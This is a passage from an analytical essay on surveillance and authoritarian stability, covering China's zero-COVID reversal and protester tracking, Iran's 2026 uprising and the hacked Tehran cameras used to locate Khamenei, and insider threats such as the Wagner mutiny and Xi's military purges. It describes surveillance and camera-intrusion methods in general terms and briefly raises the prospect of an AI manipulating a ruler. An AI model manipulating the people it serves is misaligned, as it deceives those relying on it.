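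Xu doubts that economic damage fully explains the end of zero-COVID, because China did fairly well under the policy in 2020 and 2021 and rarely drops other policies that hurt growth. He calls the protests "small and scattered" and thinks the decisive change was that officials and business owners stopped supporting the controls in 2022. He thinks the elite had probably agreed to end them long before the congress and waited until it was over. The timing of the Twenty Measures fits this account, but Xi's published speeches give it little support. In March and May he forcefully defended the policy and threatened officials who let the virus spread.

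The evidence that protest mattered comes from a few days in late November. On 22 November the government was still promising that the policy would not change. On the 27th *People's Daily* printed a commentary, under a pseudonym reserved for the leadership's views, that promised to maintain zero-COVID. The next day another commentary under the same pseudonym did not mention zero-COVID. A district party committee in Hangzhou later studied the instructions of an unannounced meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top decision-making body. Pei infers from these clues, and from a meeting of security chiefs on the 28th, that the Standing Committee met on the 27th and decided both to end the policy and to suppress the protests.

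This is an inference, but a good one, because budgets and infection rates changed little between one day's newspaper and the next, while the protests had just spread across the country. Pei and Thornton both conclude that protest was a secondary cause that affected the timing. Costs and Omicron had probably made the policy unsustainable already, and without the protests the government would have relaxed it more gradually.

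Beijing has never said publicly that protest was a main reason for ending zero-COVID. In early December Xi told Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, that people, mainly students, were frustrated after three years of COVID and that the milder Omicron variant allowed looser restrictions, DW reported. State media later described the whole sequence as correct and scientific. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at the Central Party School's newspaper, told the South China Morning Post for *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* that the protests had clearly pushed the leadership to move faster.

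### How the police found the protesters

The police traced many protesters within days, largely through their phones. Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes a man named Zhang who wore a balaclava and goggles to the Beijing protest. When he thought plainclothes officers were following him, he changed his jacket in some bushes and got home. The police called the next day to say his phone had been in the area, and twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, although he had not told them where he lived. The report also describes small boxes that imitate phone masts and record the phones of everyone who passes. The police told another man, who had taken off his mask at one point, that facial recognition had identified him.

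Police also used older methods. Thornton describes informants, searches of phones on Shanghai's streets and subways, and checks on the close contacts of people already under arrest. In AFP's *China police deploy high-tech tools to crush protests* (2022), the human rights lawyer Wang Shengsheng suspected that Beijing police had also used health codes scanned in taxis on the way to the protests, but said she did not know exactly how they had done it. Although officers did come to Zhang's door, much of the other evidence comes from what officers told the people they questioned, and officers have a reason to exaggerate what their equipment can do.

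The method also caught people who had done nothing. Many of Wang's callers from Beijing said they had only walked past the protest. These mistakes made little extra work for the police, because most of the detentions she heard about lasted less than a day and usually ended with a warning or a promise not to protest again, so the police could contact everyone whose phone had been nearby.

The police later rearrested some people after reconstructing their WeChat contacts. They asked them about women's book clubs, feminist activity, sexual orientation and foreign messaging apps, looking for the "foreign forces" that officials blamed for the protests. Thornton thinks these forces probably did not exist, and that the search kept the authorities from seeing how unorganized the protesters were. If she is right, the police knew who had protested but misunderstood why. Dozens of people were still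 in detention in early 2023.

### What the center knew

The reopening is also a test of how well informed the leadership was. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention reported about 81,000 COVID deaths in hospitals between 9 December 2022 and 30 January 2023. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times. Four studies estimated national totals, from about 713,000 to 1.87 million, but they used indirect methods, such as counting web searches about funerals, and the review rated all four at high risk of bias. Some models that count only COVID deaths give much lower totals, down to 153,000, though *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimated 1.41 million.

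China's leaders may not have believed the low official death count. In one district of Shanghai, researchers working from official death records found 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, compared with the roughly 7,650 they would have expected. Part of the state therefore held accurate numbers. The danger was also known beforehand. In May 2022, a widely cited model projected 1.55 million COVID deaths over six months if an Omicron wave spread through the country.

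The country was still unprepared. Pei argues that stocking fever medicine, adding hospital beds or pressing harder to vaccinate the elderly could have looked like doubt about Xi's policy, so few local officials would risk it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace described this failure, in which subordinates are afraid to act on bad news. Better software would not have helped, because the forecast was already available. Australia gave up zero-COVID in August 2021 and New Zealand in November 2021, about a year before China did.

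The government had known about nearly every infection only because it could make everyone take a test, so it lost its best source of data when compulsory testing ended. It reported 4,128 cases on 23 December, which the health commission later identified as the peak of the wave. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that the virus infected about 88 percent of the population between 15 and 31 December, which works out at tens of millions of people a day. They had to base this partly on an online survey run by a website for a government ministry.

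The death toll after reopening does not show that zero-COVID was a mistake from the start. In *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Huang, Li and Yin (2023) estimated that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal while the policy lasted, and 767,000 fewer after they included deaths following reopening. But they used the lowest of the four national estimates of those later deaths, and the highest would give a net increase in deaths.

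### Whiplash and survival

Anastasopoulos and Lian use China's abrupt end to zero-COVID as their main example of "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which a regime tightens control around sensitive moments, then loosens it abruptly and repairs the damage with propaganda. They trace the cycle to the calibration dilemma, the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. They argue that rigid cutoffs built up grievances until people protested, and that a surveillance system designed to find individuals could not contain a crowd with a shared complaint.

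Prediction errors explain little of the abrupt swing in China's COVID policy. Most of the hardship would have remained if every red health code had been correct, because the rules required officials to isolate everyone infected and their close contacts. Infections that double every 4.7 days grow more than eightyfold in a month, and the number of people confined under the rules grows with them. Officials with a perfect test would have confined at least as many people. The policy was unstable because the leadership would not change a rule that had stopped working, and nobody below could safely tell it to.

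The protests are stronger evidence for the brittleness camp. China's police had one of the world's most advanced surveillance systems, yet people in at least 39 cities protested within a few days of each other. Thornton attributes this to the uniformity of the controls. Factory workers in Zhengzhou and students in Nanjing normally have different complaints, but the same lockdowns, tests and quarantines had given them a shared one. The police AI that Beraja and colleagues studied reduced local unrest in ordinary times, but that finding may not hold when the whole country is angry about the same thing.

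The durability camp emphasizes how little came of the protests. Even 100,000 protesters would have been about one in 14,000 of the population. The gatherings lasted days, and no organization connected the workers, the students and the Chinese abroad who supported them. The party made a concession, traced the participants and still governs nearly four years later. Pei also sees some strength in the reversal, because Xi gave up a failing policy for which he had claimed enormous credit.

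The abrupt end of zero-COVID is good evidence that policy can be unstable in a heavily surveilled autocracy. It is weak evidence about whether the regime itself is unstable, because even a brittle regime would very probably have survived protests this small and brief.

The effect on the next crisis is harder to judge. Zhang expected the police visits to make it very difficult to mobilize people again, but anyone who saw the protests also saw the controls disappear within two weeks. In Kuran's model, that success would matter less than how many others a person expects to protest, and many people in China now know that this number can be large.

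## Iran's cameras, the 2026 uprising and the killing of Khamenei

China's leaders ended the 2022 protests with arrests and a concession. In January 2026 Iran's leaders faced a much larger uprising, and their forces shot thousands of people. Seven weeks later an Israeli air strike killed the country's ruler, Ali Khamenei, whom Israel had located partly through hacked traffic cameras in Tehran. The regime survived both the uprising and his death.

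Iranians elect a president and a parliament, but the supreme leader, a cleric whom voters cannot remove, outranks both. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, reports directly to him. The IRGC also controls the Basij, a large militia that recruits through mosques.

### Watching women, then protesters

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests spread across the country, and hundreds of people died in the crackdown. The government expanded its surveillance afterwards, but had begun building it earlier. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026), an investigation for the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, describes leaked contracts for FindFace, a Russian facial recognition program. Its maker, NtechLab, licensed it to an Iranian start-up in August 2019. In 2020 a front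 company paid about €80,000 for a version that could search recorded video for any of 100 million faces. A 2021 contract, worth about €180,000, covered live identification through 200 cameras. Internal documents showed that the IRGC and the Ministry of Intelligence used the software, which can also list the people who regularly appear near a suspect.

These prices are relevant to whether closed societies can get good AI. Despite heavy Western sanctions, Iran bought a capable system from another autocracy for less than the price of a house in many capitals.

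Iran's government announced in the summer of 2022 that it would use facial recognition to check how women dressed. It now uses subway cameras to look for women without headscarves. *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that police in Isfahan in 2025 used devices that trick phones into transmitting their identification numbers, and card readers that picked up data from the identity cards of women walking past. Many of these women then received threatening texts.

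All this made it easier to identify women who broke the rule, but it did not make them obey. By November 2026 even the daughters of some officials were going out with their hair uncovered, the Hindustan Times reported, and compliance had begun to decline before the war. Identifying a woman deters her only if the state is willing to punish her, and punishing very large numbers of women had already set off one national uprising.

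### January 2026

The new protests began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran's markets closed their shops over inflation and the collapse of the currency. Within days crowds were calling for the end of clerical rule. *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), published by the UK Home Office, collects reports of what followed. Researchers at two American think tanks counted 31 protests on 31 December and 70 on 2 January, mostly in small and medium-sized towns. The protests peaked on 8 January. By the end of the month the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) had recorded 656 gatherings in 201 cities, across all 31 provinces.

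The government had warned people that it was watching. Late in December some protesters received texts saying that the authorities had noted their "presence at illegal gatherings", probably from phone location data. Police also released a video called "Identifiable Sounds". *Drones, automation and speed*, by Stephen N R, draws on CNN's reporting to describe the video, which shows drones hovering outside apartment windows to find people chanting against Khamenei, and officers putting warning stickers on their doors. The caption reads "Everything is under surveillance." This is a clear case of the panopticon bluff, since the police wanted people to know about the drones.

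On 8 January the government cut off the internet and most phone lines and jammed many of the illegal Starlink satellite terminals that some Iranians use. That evening security forces began shooting at crowds across the country. Amnesty International found that they fired rifles and shotguns from streets and rooftops, often at people's heads and chests. The think tanks counted 116 protests in their 9 January update, 22 in the update two days later and none in the one on the 14th, though the blackout hid some protests from them.

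It also hid how many people died. *Iran protest victim* (Chaharmahaliyan, 2026), a DW report, says the authorities have put the toll at just over 3,100, while HRANA has confirmed more than 7,000 deaths and investigated thousands more. The official figure is hard to believe, because in January an unnamed Iranian official told Reuters that the authorities had verified at least 5,000 deaths, including about 500 members of the security forces. Iran International, a London-based broadcaster, put the toll at 12,000 or more, and a source inside Iran told CBS News that it could be as high as 20,000. Abdelilah and Métézeau cite early estimates of more than 30,000, which nobody has verified. At the end of January HRANA had 6,221 confirmed deaths and 17,091 cases under investigation, so the total would have been about 23,300 even if every case had proved to be a death from the crackdown. HRANA has surely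 missed some deaths, but the evidence needed to support the higher claims has not appeared.

### What the cameras did not prevent

Iran had some of the most extensive surveillance outside China but still had its largest uprising since the 1979 revolution. As in China in 2022, cameras did not prevent mass protest once the whole country shared a grievance, and the texts did not stop the protests from growing.

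A defender of the cameras could reply that Iran's system was more limited than it sounds. The known contract for live identification covered 200 cameras, while Tehran alone has tens of thousands. The early protests were concentrated in smaller towns, perhaps because people there felt less closely watched. But by 8 January large crowds were also out in Tehran and Mashhad, and Mashhad's city government had bought its own facial recognition. Nobody knows how many more people would have come out without the cameras, or whether the police were using FindFace on those nights, though an Iranian security researcher told Abdelilah and Métézeau that he assumed they were.

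The surveillance mattered more after the protesters had gone home. As the government restored some internet access, police used facial recognition and phone data to identify suspected protesters, sometimes picking out the wrong person, then detained them and interrogated them for hours. They also cut off the phone service of people who had posted about the protests. Mahdi Saremifar of Holistic Resilience, a digital rights group, told The Indian Express that the government "ends up with a long list of names" and can visit each person a month or two later. Police used simpler methods too, such as demanding the names of wounded patients from hospitals.

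HRANA counted 42,324 arrests by late January. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the judiciary's figure of 10,538 people referred for prosecution by 17 February. In September, the national police chief put the number of arrests so far at 6,000, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026). That is fewer than the number already referred for prosecution in February, so he may have counted only arrests by his own force.

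These arrests appear to have frightened people. An October Reuters report, *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), drew on more than 75 interviews and described the fiercest repression in decades. Many Iranians said people who wanted to protest were too afraid. But they had also seen the shootings and a wave of executions, so it is impossible to separate the fear of being identified from the fear of being killed. Some people still take risks that police can detect without cameras, such as closing their shops in protest. Shopkeepers in several western cities did so on 16 September, the anniversary of Amini's death, while security forces patrolled the streets, according to Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026).

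### What stopped the crowds

The uprising most likely ended because the security forces obeyed orders to shoot. The IRGC, the Basij, the police and plainclothes agents all took part. They kept firing despite their own losses, which HRANA put at 214 dead among government-affiliated forces.

The shutdown is the main rival explanation, since it made it hard for people to organize or see how many others were protesting. But crowds filled the streets of Tehran on the night of 9 January, a full day after the internet went down. The shutdown also made it harder for the police to monitor people, because the government took several days to restore even the domestic websites and apps, which it had promoted partly because they are easier to monitor. The protesters' lack of weapons must have mattered too, though it mattered because the government was willing to use its own.

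The loyalty of the soldiers and police is an inference, because outsiders have no reliable count of those who refused to fire. A regime close to mutiny might have looked the same from abroad. Some of the men may have obeyed because they expected no mercy from a new government, and that motive would have grown stronger after the massacre. Whatever their reasons, they decided the outcome, and cameras could not have replaced them. A ruler with machines that could replace armed men would not have to worry about the men's motives.

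### How Israel tracked the bodyguards

The account of the hacked cameras comes from anonymous sources. Two people told the Financial Times, whose article ran in The Irish Times as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and sent the images to servers in Israel. One camera near Khamenei's offices on Pasteur Street showed where bodyguards and drivers parked their own cars. Algorithms recorded each guard's address, working hours, route to work and the official he usually protected. Israel could then learn about the movements of well-hidden officials by watching their drivers.

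The guards were producing passive behavioral data, like the drivers in Xinjiang, but here a foreign enemy was collecting it.

The Associated Press confirmed much of this with an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, in an article SecurityWeek ran as *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*. The two reports share even the detail about the parked cars, so their sources may overlap. Israeli officials also have a motive to talk about cameras, since it frightens Iran's leaders and draws attention away from spies.

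The cameras were one of hundreds of sources of intelligence. Israel had also penetrated the mobile phone networks, and the CIA had a human source whose information the Financial Times described as "even more concrete". When Israel and the United States learned that Khamenei would meet senior officials on the morning of Saturday 28 February, they changed the timing of an attack they had planned for months. Israel interfered with about a dozen phone masts nearby so that the guards' phones would seem busy to anyone who called to warn them. Its jets then fired as many as 30 precision munitions at the compound.

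Khamenei could have made all this useless by going underground. One source said he had two bunkers that Israeli bombs could not have reached. A month later, Israeli officials were still puzzled that he and his advisers had met above ground while an American fleet waited offshore.

### One ruler or six

On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. The strike had injured Mojtaba and killed his wife. He has not appeared in public or released a recording since, and he communicates in writing or through deputies.

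Analysts disagree about who is in charge. In July Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. In November the Hindustan Times similarly described a committee of six from the Supreme National Security Council: the president, the foreign minister, the speaker of parliament, the commander of the IRGC, the chief of the general staff and Mohsen Rezaei, the council's secretary. Four of the six come from the military or the IRGC. Hossein Taeb, the head of the Basij, controls domestic security largely on his own.

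Azizi (2026), an analyst at the International Crisis Group, disagrees in *Tehran Games*. He thinks Mojtaba is consolidating power through Rezaei, whom Mojtaba chose for the council in August. The formal rules support this reading, since the supreme leader must confirm the council's decisions, as Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* points out. But the president has said he has had difficulty communicating with Mojtaba. Both accounts could be true if the committee runs daily affairs while Mojtaba places his own men on it.

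On either account, Iran's regime survived Khamenei's death. Israel's military says it has killed more than 250 other senior officials, and more militant subordinates have often replaced them. President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government, and some celebrated Khamenei's death in the streets, but no uprising followed. Senior Israeli officials called the regime resilient and stable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*. The regime's armed men were evidently loyal to something other than Khamenei himself, which is notable because insiders often remove dictators.

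The brittleness camp can answer that this is a short test under unusual conditions. The Hindustan Times reports that the war strengthened patriotic feeling, which may fade, while the economy shrank by 10 percent in a year. Taeb's men hold nightly rallies to occupy the squares and have given rifles to supporters. He has also overseen nearly 700 executions this year, though a UN count to August found that only 27 of those executed were January protesters. A government confident of public support would need less of this. Still, the Hindustan Times finds that the new leadership makes decisions faster than Khamenei did and could quite possibly stay in power for a long time.

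Mojtaba's isolation may do slower damage. A ruler who cannot safely use a phone or attend a meeting depends on a few deputies for information, and they can choose what he hears. His hiding therefore creates the dictator's dilemma, which usually begins with subjects too frightened to speak honestly.

### Whether the weakness is Iran's or general

Conor Healy, who studies surveillance technology at the research publisher IPVM, told the Associated Press that the systems authoritarian states build to secure their rule may make their leaders easier to find. Iran's internet shutdown system is a better example of this than its traffic cameras, some of which Tehran would need even if nobody ever protested. Iran had routed communications through central hubs so that it could cut citizens off, which meant that messages from the regime's own guards and advisers passed through the same hubs. Israeli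 officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they had broken into these hubs, as well as payment platforms and databases belonging to the security forces. A new AI system searched the results for clues to where leaders were. Gathering data in one place, which Harari argues benefits dictatorships, also means that a spy needs to break into only one place.

Some of the weakness was particular to Iran. Sanctions made it hard to buy up-to-date equipment, so it relied on older systems, Chinese electronics and pirated copies of Windows. It also ignored clear warnings. An exile group leaked footage from a Tehran prison in 2021, and in 2022 another claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 of the city's cameras. In September 2025 a senior member of parliament said publicly that Israel controlled all the cameras at Tehran's intersections. Few other countries have an enemy like Israel, whose foreign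 intelligence service made Iran its priority in 2001.

But badly secured cameras are common everywhere. The security engineer Paul Marrapese told the Associated Press that a scan this year had found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds, of which nearly 2,000 were in Iran. Iran has about 1 percent of the world's people but under 0.1 percent of those feeds. The scan may understate Iran's share, since the country's internet was down for part of the year and the scan would miss government cameras on closed networks. Hamas hacked Israeli cameras before its attack of October 2023, Russia has hacked cameras in Kyiv, and Iran used cameras in Jerusalem to check the damage from its missiles in 2025. The sanctions on Iran had not left Israel or Ukraine short of software.

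In Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, the security researcher Matt Brown explains that designers of closed networks often assume no intruder will get in, so the cameras inside may not even require passwords. One disloyal employee can be enough to let an intruder in. An intelligence agency can also buy the same model of camera and search it for flaws, or tamper with equipment before delivery. Some newer cameras analyze faces on the device and transmit the results, so an intruder gets the identifications along with the pictures.

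The weakness therefore looks general, though better-equipped states can reduce it. China makes its own cameras, but somebody still left the Xinjiang tracking records unsecured. A foreign state could use stolen surveillance data to recruit or blackmail officials almost anywhere, but few governments would bomb the leader of a nuclear power. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its attempts to close the gaps did not work for long. In 2025 it restricted its bodyguards' use of mobile phones, but this set Israeli intelligence back only until the guards finished their shifts and checked their messages.

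## Threats from inside the regime: Russia's 2023 mutiny and China's military purges

Iran's regime got through 2026 largely because its soldiers and police stayed loyal. Governments use most of the systems described so far on the public, but dictators have lost power to their own colleagues more often than to popular uprisings.

### How dictators lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), collected the cases between 1946 and 2008 in which an authoritarian leader lost office by unconstitutional means. This leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of the leaders fell:

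| Cause | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Software that prevented every protest would have saved about a fifth of these leaders, and perhaps a few more, since some insiders act against a leader only because crowds are already protesting.

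Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, including the vote of Khrushchev's colleagues against him. Other researchers use the word only for seizures of power by the military, and those have become much rarer. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) extends Svolik's data to 2012. Military coups removed about half of the autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s. As coups declined, the share who fell to revolts, meaning mass protests, strikes or riots, rose from 4 percent to 12 percent after the Cold War. It was one in four from 2010 to 2012, though that period includes the Arab Spring.

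Insiders still remove more leaders than crowds do if the count includes decisions that elites make behind closed doors, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. Crowds also often need help from insiders. In December 1989 about 100,000 Romanians turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally his government had called. He ordered the security forces to disperse them, but once protests had spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest. A policy brief from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, describes a finding by Djuve and Knutsen (2025) that mass protest often changes a regime by giving those at the top a reason to change it themselves.

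### What AI could offer a nervous ruler

Svolik traces the danger to two features of dictatorship. No court or other independent body can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and either side may use violence to settle a dispute. Both sides therefore have reason to hide their plans. Dictators have traditionally relied on informers to uncover plots, but informers can lie, settle scores or join in, and the dictator has to trust whoever supervises them.

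Steven Feldstein writes that one advantage of AI for autocrats is that it "helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems" (*Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*). These problems arise when someone has to act through subordinates who have their own aims. AI might reduce them by replacing some subordinates and monitoring the rest. If software does the work of a thousand policemen, the ruler has a thousand fewer people to keep loyal. A language model could also read every senior officer's messages, compare his salary with the property his relatives own, and detect that two commanders with no work in common have eaten at the same restaurant three times in a month.

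China has tried something similar on local officials. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on a system called Zero Trust, which compared government databases to find signs of corruption, such as unexplained property. In trials covering 30 counties and cities, it had helped catch more than 8,700 officials. Several local governments then switched it off. The officials who had to approve the software were among those it could expose.

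A smaller share of flags are false when a ruler monitors senior officers than when he monitors the whole population. Suppose 5 of a country's 2,000 most senior officers are plotting, and software correctly classifies 99 percent of plotters and 99 percent of loyal officers. It would probably flag all five plotters and about 20 loyal officers, so one flag in five would be right. In the earlier example of a million people, with the same accuracy and one threat in 10,000, only one flag in a hundred was right. Interrogators can question 25 officers in a week, but falsely accusing a general is more dangerous for the ruler than falsely accusing a shopkeeper, because the general may command troops.

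### Why plotters are hard to catch

The 99 percent figure is an assumption, and a generous one for plotters. Coup attempts are rare and differ from one another, so software has few examples to learn from. Plotters are often trained in secrecy, and some will know what the system flags. Generals also have legitimate reasons to meet each other and move troops, so their preparations stand out less than an ordinary citizen's sudden meetings with strangers.

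Plotters are still vulnerable to monitoring because they have to sound out colleagues before they can act, and any colleague might report them. Even crude software makes that first conversation riskier, since neither person can be sure that nobody else is listening. The panopticon bluff may work better on generals than on the public, because generals have more to lose and a plot that never grows beyond one person is harmless.

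The people who operate the system are also a danger to the ruler. Ben Ali had run Tunisia's national security service before he removed President Habib Bourguiba in 1987. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee at dinner, and in 2023 the commander of Gabon's Republican Guard overthrew President Ali Bongo. AI could concentrate this power further, since one security chief with good software would know more about the elite than anyone else and could decide which warnings reached the ruler. Dictators often protect themselves by having rival agencies watch each other, but dividing the data among those agencies means giving up the single central database that Harari thought would favor dictatorship. Handing the job to an AI would not remove the danger if the AI could manipulate the ruler, as Harari later feared.

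Monitoring may also provoke the coup it is supposed to prevent. Suppose an officer cares only about avoiding ruin. Let *q* be the chance that the ruler will purge him if he does nothing, and *s* the chance that a coup would succeed if he joined it. Doing nothing saves him with probability 1 − *q*, so he does better by joining when

*s* > 1 − *q*, or *s* + *q* > 1

If an officer thinks his chance of being purged (*q*) is 10 percent, a coup looks attractive to him only if its chance of success (*s*) is above 90 percent. If he thinks his chance of being purged is 80 percent, even a coup with a 25 percent chance of success looks attractive. Monitoring lowers *s* because it catches plots early, but it raises *q* if it flags loyal officers or if officers believe it will. It makes the ruler safer only if it lowers *s* by more than it raises *q*.

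Svolik describes how regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council, held under formal rules, can also calm such fears. The dictator's allies can see whether he is keeping to their bargain, so a misunderstanding is less likely to turn into a fight. Software that watches the allies does not reassure them in this way, because they learn nothing about him from it.

### The Wagner mutiny

Yevgeny Prigozhin ran the Wagner Group, a private army that had fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. He held no government office, but the state supplied his weapons and let him recruit in prisons. In the spring of 2023 he posted videos accusing the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition from his men. In June Shoigu ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with his ministry by 1 July, which would have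 ended Wagner's independence. Putin backed the order, but Prigozhin refused to sign.

On 23 June Prigozhin accused the army of attacking one of his camps. By the next morning his men had taken over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, which was helping to direct the war in Ukraine. A column drove north toward Moscow, and Wagner shot down several military aircraft on the way, killing their crews. Putin called the mutiny treason. That evening Aleksandr Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, announced a deal, and Prigozhin turned back the column, which by his own account had come within 200 kilometers of Moscow. The authorities dropped the criminal case against him. He died in a plane crash on 23 August, and the Kremlin denied having had him killed.

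Russia is one of the world's larger surveillance states. Its law gives the domestic security service, the FSB, direct access to phone and internet traffic, and Moscow's police use facial recognition on a very large network of cameras. None of this stopped an armed column from advancing along a main highway. Better detection may not have helped much, because Prigozhin's quarrel with the ministry was already public. Western officials told the Wall Street Journal that the FSB had learned two days in advance of a plan to capture Shoigu and Gerasimov. Viktor Zolotov, who heads Russia's National Guard, said that leaks from Prigozhin's own camp had warned of a rebellion between 22 and 25 June, though he had an interest in making his service look alert. If both accounts are right, human sources gave the state advance warning.

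Putin's harder problem was that he had let two subordinates fight for months and then sided with one. The July deadline raised Prigozhin's *q* close to 1, at least for his army. He said afterwards that he had marched to prevent Wagner's destruction, not to overthrow the government. Few units on the route tried to stop the column, and software might have identified in advance which officers would stand aside. No public evidence shows that AI played any part in detecting or missing the mutiny.

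Those who think AI will make dictatorships brittle can fairly point out that the mutiny arose quickly and met little resistance at first, while those who expect durability can point out that the regime survived and Prigozhin was dead within two months. One mutiny that ended in a day can't settle which side is right about AI.

### The removal of China's generals

Xi Jinping's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had little control over his commanders. When the US defense secretary asked him in 2011 about that day's test flight of a new stealth fighter, Hu seemed unaware of it, according to Deccan Herald's *How China’s leader lost faith in his generals*. Xi came to power determined to avoid this. He chairs the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, and since 2023 he has removed nearly all the generals on it.

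In October 2025 the party dismissed nine officers, including one of the commission's two vice chairmen, He Weidong. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations into the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, a longtime associate of Xi, and into Liu Zhenli, the chief of joint staff. The party's leadership expelled both men on 21 September. The official charges, reported in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), were forming cliques, disloyalty to the party and taking huge bribes in return for promotions. Only one of the six generals who joined Xi on the commission in 2022 is left. Fravel's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026) calls the commission "organizationally decapitated".

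Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, built a database of generals and lieutenant generals. By February 2026 the authorities had officially purged 36 since 2022, and another 65 were missing or possibly purged. Of the 47 men who held the rank of full general in 2022 or reached it later, 41 are in one of these groups. The second count is based on absences from important meetings, so it may include some men who were ill or had moved to other jobs. One theater commander went missing and then reappeared.

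Nothing published shows that AI had a part in this. Xinhua credits the investigations to the commission's own disciplinary authority and does not mention software. That authority may well use software to search phones and bank records, but bribery cases can also come from audits, confessions and tips from rivals. Any help AI gave Xi in vetting officers was not enough. Of the 35 generals and admirals he promoted to the top rank from 2020 onwards, 32 appear to have come under investigation, according to Lin and colleagues. Either the vetting missed a great deal or the investigators later accused men who had done nothing unusual.

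Widespread corruption makes this hard to sort out. If nine generals in ten have taken bribes, software that finds bribery will be right about almost everyone it flags but will do little to help Xi identify the disloyal ones, and he will still have to choose whom to punish.

### Strong control or weak trust

One argument that the purges show strong control is that Xi removed the country's most senior general and met no visible resistance. The Lowy Institute's *Purging the generals confirms Xi's absolute power* reads the purge this way. Svolik distinguishes dictators whose allies can still threaten them from "established autocrats", who have gathered so much power that their allies cannot. Established autocrats tend to lose office for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. In 2012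 Svolik cited China as a country where formal institutions made power-sharing work, but it would be hard to cite it that way now.

Nobody in China's military is publicly known to have attempted a coup during the purges, which also suggests that the regime has its generals under control. If a general had known in 2022 that 41 of the 47 men at his rank would be gone or missing within about four years, the formula above implies that a coup with a better than 13 percent chance of success would have been worth joining. This exaggerates his incentive, because a purge in China usually means disgrace or prison, while a failed coup could mean death. He also could not have known the numbers in advance, and each man may have expected to be spared. The lack of a known attempt fits a system in which officers are afraid to approach one another about a coup, but party commissars and informers could have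 produced the same fear without AI.

Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, sees less evidence of Xi's control in the purges. He tested four explanations against the careers of 43 purged officers: a cleanup of one corrupt sector, a fight between factions, Xi's wish to hold on to power, and a broad attempt to make the military ready for war by 2027. He concludes that the last fits best, because most of the officers had no career link to the two men supposed to have led a faction, and after June 2024 the investigations spread from missile and equipment officers to operational commanders in general. But if Xi still has to purge on this scale after nearly 15 years in office, his earlier orders to behave professionally did not work. Wuthnow thinks Xi has shown that he can remove powerful men but not that he can control the bureaucracy under them.

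Both readings could be correct, since a ruler may be able to dismiss anyone and still trust no one. ISDP's *Command without Trust* notes that Zhang Youxia had always sounded loyal in public. Xi calls officials who profess loyalty but ignore the party's decisions "two-faced" cadres. They practice Kuran's preference falsification inside the party, and purges give everyone else more reason to do so. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, suggested to the BBC that the scale of the purges may depend more on how secure Xi feels than on how much corruption there is, according to ČT24's *Si upevňuje moc. Čistky v Číně zasahují i armádní špičky*. Outsiders cannot see how secure he feels. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026) calls what is known about the purges "at best partial".

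In 2024 China's military twice began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of something Beijing objected to. In 2025 it took 19 days to begin them in April and 12 in December, and Lin and colleagues think the loss of commanders in the purges was the likely reason. Routine activity around Taiwan and elsewhere still increased that year, so the damage seems to be limited to more complex operations. The Lowy Institute also doubts that the remaining officers will give Xi frank advice, and Martin Hála, a Czech China scholar, told ČT24 that the system now relies on its leader being infallible. This is the dictator's dilemma with generals instead of citizens. An AI that reads the generals' messages would not make them any more willing to tell Xi that an invasion plan won't work.

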